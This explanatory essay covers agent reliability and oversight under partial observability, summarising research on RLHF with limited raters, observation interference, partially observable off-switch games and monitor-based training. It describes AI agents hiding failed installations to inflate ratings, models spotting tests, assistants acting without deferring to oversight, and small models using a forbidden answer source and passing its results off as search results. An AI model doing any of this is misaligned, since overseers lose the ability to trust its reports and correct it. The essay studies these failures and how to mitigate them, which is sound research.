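Long tasks give an agent more chances to go wrong. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, its failures are independent and a single failure ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is

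0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

If the agent notices and repairs nine failures in ten, only one step in 1,000 does lasting damage, and its chance of success rises to

0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

If it repairs only half its failures, the figure is 61%. An agent's ability to recover can therefore matter as much as its accuracy at each step. Hidden state makes recovery harder because a mistake may not show until much later, as with the pump that leaks only after assembly.

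Real failures usually aren't independent. Suppose that in 1% of tasks a hidden condition makes every step fail, and in the other 99% every step succeeds. The agent still gets 99% of steps right, but it now completes 99% of its tasks instead of 37%. At the other extreme, an agent that makes exactly one fatal mistake in every 100-step task also gets 99% of steps right and completes none. To estimate how often an agent will finish a long task, a tester has to run long tasks or find out how its failures cluster. (In continuous control, an error can also grow exponentially from one step to the next.)

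### What makes agents more predictable

This argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. Where feedback is quick and accurate, an agent can correct its mistakes, and its results may be easy to predict even if its individual actions aren't. For example, a good driver's small steering movements are hard to predict, but the car stays in its lane. Similarly, Rabanser and colleagues found that language-model agents chose much the same kinds of action in each run but varied their order. The agents also recovered from most of the tool failures that the researchers introduced, probably because a failed tool usually returns an error message.

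Better inference can also make behaviour more regular. Two agents with the same goal will tend to act alike if they estimate the hidden state correctly, but can go wrong in different ways if they guess badly. Training can encourage this kind of generalisation. In each of four video games, Ghosh and colleagues trained four policies on overlapping samples of levels and penalised them for disagreeing. On new levels, the combined policy clearly outscored a standard one in three of the games and matched it in the fourth.

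Rabanser and colleagues accept that an agent that always succeeds would need no separate measure of reliability, because it would also be perfectly consistent. But they point out that current agents are far from perfect, and that two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways.

An agent that is better at inferring hidden facts is also better at telling whether it is being tested. According to Infobae, OpenAI says that its models detect tests more easily with each generation, and that a test environment realistic enough for one generation may look artificial to the next. More capable models may therefore behave more consistently within tests and within real work, while the difference between their behavior in the two settings grows. Whether that happens depends on how well developers can train models to act the same way in both.

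For some controllers, engineers can prove how the controller will behave instead of testing a sample of situations. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype neural networks for ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. For example, they proved that one network would always advise a sharp right turn if another aircraft was close and approaching from the left, within a specified range of positions and speeds. The proof covered every combination of inputs in that range, including ones that nobody had tested.

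The ACAS Xu networks had five inputs and 300 artificial neurons each, which made the proofs feasible. Nobody has comparable proofs for the behaviour of language models with billions of parameters. The ACAS Xu proofs start from the measured position of the other aircraft, so if a sensor reports the wrong position, the network can behave exactly as the proof guarantees and still give bad advice.

Engineers can still put a simple, verified controller between a complex agent and the motors. A speed limiter on a robot arm, for example, can keep the arm below a set speed whatever the model outputs. That reduces the worst damage the arm can do but doesn't make its next movement easier to predict.

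## When the people judging an agent see only part of what it does

The people who train and supervise an agent also have incomplete information. They may see a log or a final answer, but not most of the agent's work.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people say which of two model outputs they prefer, over many such pairs. The developer fits a reward function to their choices, then uses reinforcement learning to train the model to score highly on that function.

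This assumes that the raters can tell what happened. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. They sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because on video it looked like a grasp.

### A rater who has to guess

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, work out what RLHF teaches an agent in this situation. In their model, the agent sees the full state but the rater sees only observations o, such as the lines of a log. The rater has a belief B(s | o) about which sequence of states s produced them, and judges the log by its expected total reward:

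G_obs(o) = Σ_s B(s | o) G(s)

G(s) is the true total reward. The rater usually prefers the log with the higher G_obs, and does so more reliably when the difference is large.

Standard RLHF treats these choices as if the rater had seen everything. If each state always produces the same observation and the developer can collect unlimited comparisons, RLHF favours the policy that looks best to the rater on average, even if another policy is better.

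Real people don't calculate expected rewards, and Lang and colleagues expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as in their model. The rater in the model also doesn't know the agent's policy. An ideal Bayesian rater who knew it exactly would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing any logs.

### Hiding a failed installation

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, an agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. The agent earns 1 point for the drivers and 10 for a working CUDA, and loses 5 if the CUDA attempt fails. It can also suppress error messages, but it loses 6 points for a hidden failure because the user dislikes not being told. Suppose half of all attempts succeed.

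If only the drivers appear in the log, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failure. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so if the rater thinks these are equally likely, the log looks worth −2. A log with the failure visible is worth 1 − 5 = −4, so the rater prefers the log with the failure hidden.

| After installing the drivers, the agent | True value | Value to the rater |
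|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

RLHF trains the agent to hide errors, which leaves the user half a point worse off on average but looks a full point better to the rater. Once the agent has learned this, the rater's 50% estimate is badly wrong, because the agent leaves a silent log only when it has failed.

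A more suspicious rater would remove the incentive to hide errors. If the rater believes there is more than a 5/6 chance that a silent log hides a failure, they will rate it lower than a visible failure, and RLHF will favour showing errors.

But a rater who is too suspicious causes a different problem. Suppose that only 10% of attempts to install CUDA succeed, and the rater is 90% sure that a silent log hides a failure. The best policy is to stop after installing the drivers, which is worth 1 but looks to the rater as if it is worth −4.4. Trying to install CUDA without hiding errors is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. RLHF therefore trains the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the rater can see from the error message that the agent hid nothing.

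### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define these two failures by comparing the policy that RLHF favours with the truly best policy:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy looks better to the rater, and the rater overestimates its results by more.
- **Overjustification:** the policy earns less true reward, but the rater underestimates its results by less.

Neither definition depends on what the agent intends. Under the assumptions above, if the policy that RLHF favours isn't truly the best, and the best policy isn't among those that RLHF favours, at least one of the two failures must occur. The reason is simple arithmetic:

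value to the rater = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

If a policy looks better than the best one but is really worse, the rater must overestimate it more or underestimate it less.

Another of their examples shows both failures. An agent can install NumPy, a software library, with a command that prints nothing if it succeeds. If the rater takes silence to mean success, the agent learns to skip the installation. If the rater takes silence to mean the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print a long log that the user doesn't want to read.

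### Rewards that no amount of feedback can reveal

A developer who knew exactly what the rater believed could try to correct for it. Lang and colleagues show that this isn't always enough, even with unlimited feedback. The feedback fits another set of total rewards G̃ just as well as the true ones, G, if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

The constant c doesn't affect which policy is best. G′ is in im Γ if it comes from assigning a reward to each state, and in ker B if it averages to zero under the rater's belief for every possible observation. If zero is the only G′ that meets both conditions, the feedback determines the rewards up to a constant. Otherwise, no learning algorithm can identify the true rewards from the feedback alone.

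The CUDA example has this problem. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose the rater who sees this log considers the two possibilities equally likely. Adding 100 points to the reward for success with suppression and subtracting 100 from the reward for success without it leaves the average unchanged, so the rater's choices stay the same. But an agent trained on the altered rewards would always suppress errors.

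The NumPy example has no such ambiguity, because the rater's judgements of other logs determine the reward for each state. Whether the rewards can be recovered therefore depends on the whole set of possible observations, not just on whether one of them is ambiguous.

### An assistant that shares the person's goals

RLHF goes wrong in these examples partly because it treats the rater's beliefs as facts. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant want the same thing, but only the person knows what it is, so the assistant has to infer it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies the best pair of policies when the person and the assistant each see only part of the world.

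This can reverse the earlier result. In their version of the CUDA example, the installation works half the time, and the person then decides whether to run an experiment. The experiment earns 1 point if CUDA works and loses 2 if it doesn't. Without a log, running it would lose half a point on average, so the person does nothing and earns 0. If the assistant switches logging on, the person runs the experiment only when CUDA works and earns 0.5 on average, so the best assistant reveals its errors.

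However, even a perfectly aligned assistant sometimes does better by interfering with what the person sees. Emmons and colleagues define interference as choosing an action that gives the person less information than another action with the same effects and reward. They find three reasons for an aligned assistant to interfere.

An assistant may hide information because it knows something it can't tell the person. Suppose a person asks for a list of available CUDA versions, and only the assistant knows which ones will work with the other software. If five are available and two will work, a person who picks at random succeeds 40% of the time, but always succeeds if the assistant hides the three that won't work. The assistant loses this reason to hide information if it has no private information, or if it can send unlimited messages without penalty and the person understands them. Emmons and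 colleagues doubt that real communication is always this good.

The assistant may also interfere to learn what the person wants. If it needs to know whether someone prefers one type of processor, it could make two similar machines look different and see which one the person picks. It doesn't need to do this if the two can communicate freely, or if the person deliberately signals the preference through their choice.

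The third reason is that more detail can lead people to make more mistakes. In one example, the better of two settings is worth either 1 or 7 points and the other is worth nothing. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary says only which setting is better. If the person makes more mistakes when the options look closer in value, the summary can lead to better choices. Under one standard model of such mistakes, the person earns an average of 3.93 points with the summary and 3.86 with the manual.

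Emmons and colleagues call this "interference" rather than "deception" because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate beliefs. Someone who knows that the assistant removes incompatible versions learns more from the short list than from the full one. Without that knowledge, the person can't tell a helpful omission from a harmful one.

### When the assistant should wait for permission

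*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) presents a simple model of whether a robot will let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the person to decide. If the person is rational and knows everything the robot knows, the robot never does better by acting at once or switching itself off than by waiting.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop the assumption that the person knows everything the assistant knows. In one of their examples, an assistant has code to delete some files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

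| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, the person must decide without knowing the type of code. Running the code is worth −1 on average with version 1.0 and 2 with version 2.0, so the person allows it only with version 2.0, and the overall average is 1.

The best plan is for the assistant to run legacy code without asking and to wait if the code is modern. Legacy code then earns 1 on average. The person approves modern code only with version 2.0, so modern code earns 2.5 on average. Overall, the plan earns an average of 1.75.

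Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant can always defer to the person without losing anything if the person knows everything the assistant knows. If the assistant knows everything the person knows, it never needs to defer. Yet they show that giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less, as can giving the assistant less information or letting the two exchange a limited number of messages. Extra information for the person still never lowers the best achievable reward.

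The file example shows how an assistant can defer less to a person who knows more. If the person doesn't know the version either, the assistant can always wait for permission and the person can always say yes. This averages 0.5, the highest any plan can reach. Once the person knows the version, the best plan requires the assistant to run legacy code without asking. The person's decision, which made no difference before, now helps with modern code.

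These results assume that asking carries no penalty, that the game has only one round, and that the person is rational and shares the assistant's goals exactly. They show that shared goals alone don't guarantee that an assistant will accept oversight, but not that a real system that avoids being switched off is acting in anyone's interest.

### Training on the final answer alone

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested what small language models learn when training rewards only their final results. In one task, the models answered questions using a search tool but could also consult a forbidden source that contained the correct answers.

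| Use of the forbidden source | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| Rewarded for correct answers only | 99.7% | 99.9% | 100% |
| With a fixed monitor added | 100% | 99.7% | 37.0% |
| With a monitor that also learns | 0% | 0% | 0% |

After training on answers alone, the models almost never answered correctly without the forbidden source. Engländer and colleagues found that agents often ignored planted solutions, but here training rewarded the models for using one. The models also presented what they had found as ordinary search results in 5–15% of cases, which is closer to deceptive inflation than to simple rule-breaking.

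Results on another task were mixed. The models played professionals who had a hidden motive or a mistake to conceal, and the researchers measured how often they deceived a user who asked about it. Training for a high score from a reward model raised Gemma's deception rate from 88% to 93%, but lowered Qwen3-4B's from 81% to 77% and Qwen3-8B's from 69% to 31%. These figures are inconsistent with Li and colleagues' statement that training drove deception to nearly 100% on all tasks.

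The search experiment is good evidence that models learn forbidden shortcuts when only the answer counts. It is weaker evidence for Lang and colleagues' model of a rater, because no human rater formed a mistaken belief about what the agent had done. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study that did involve people, in which Wen and colleagues found that language models could mislead evaluators with limited time or expertise into overrating answers and programs.

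### Correcting for what raters miss

If a developer knows that the raters thought the robot hand was holding the ball, the raters' approval is evidence that they like grasping, not hovering. Lang and colleagues tested this kind of correction with a simulated rater whose beliefs they knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four test cases, and the corrected version chose the right one in three. The researchers attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the feedback wasn't enough to determine the rewards.

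Nobody knows a real rater's beliefs this precisely. Lang and Forré therefore represent a belief as a short list of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball, instead of a probability for every sequence of states. The feedback still has to reveal how much the rater values each feature. It can't do so if, for example, the rater always believes that a robot that grasped the ball also left everything else undamaged. Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of large AI models to approximate human beliefs, but they haven't tested the idea.

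Another approach is to give the evaluator more information. Li and colleagues' learning monitor reads the agent's full record and quotes evidence for any deception it finds. A separate model, the verifier, checks the accusation, and the agent loses reward if the verifier confirms it. This method ended the use of the forbidden source and raised the share of questions the models answered correctly without it from 16–33%, before any of this training, to 38–47%. Deception in the role-playing task fell to 6–9%.

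A weaker monitor worked about as well with Qwen3-8B, although the verifier was still a copy of Qwen3-8B. When the researchers removed the verifier's check that the quoted evidence was in the record, the verifier accepted about half of the claims it should have rejected, and the agent used the forbidden source almost every time.

Full records are most useful for software agents, whose commands and results are already text. A complete record of a robot's commands and camera images may not show whether it cracked a glass or left a plug half inserted.

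Evaluators can also wait to see what happens. *RLHS* (2025) proposes using simulated hindsight to judge an AI system by how its help affects the user's later decisions and well-being. In the NumPy example, a user would discover the missing library when they first tried to use it. Waiting would help less in the CUDA example, because CUDA is missing whether the agent hid a failed installation or never tried. The user couldn't tell which had happened unless the failed attempt left some other visible damage.
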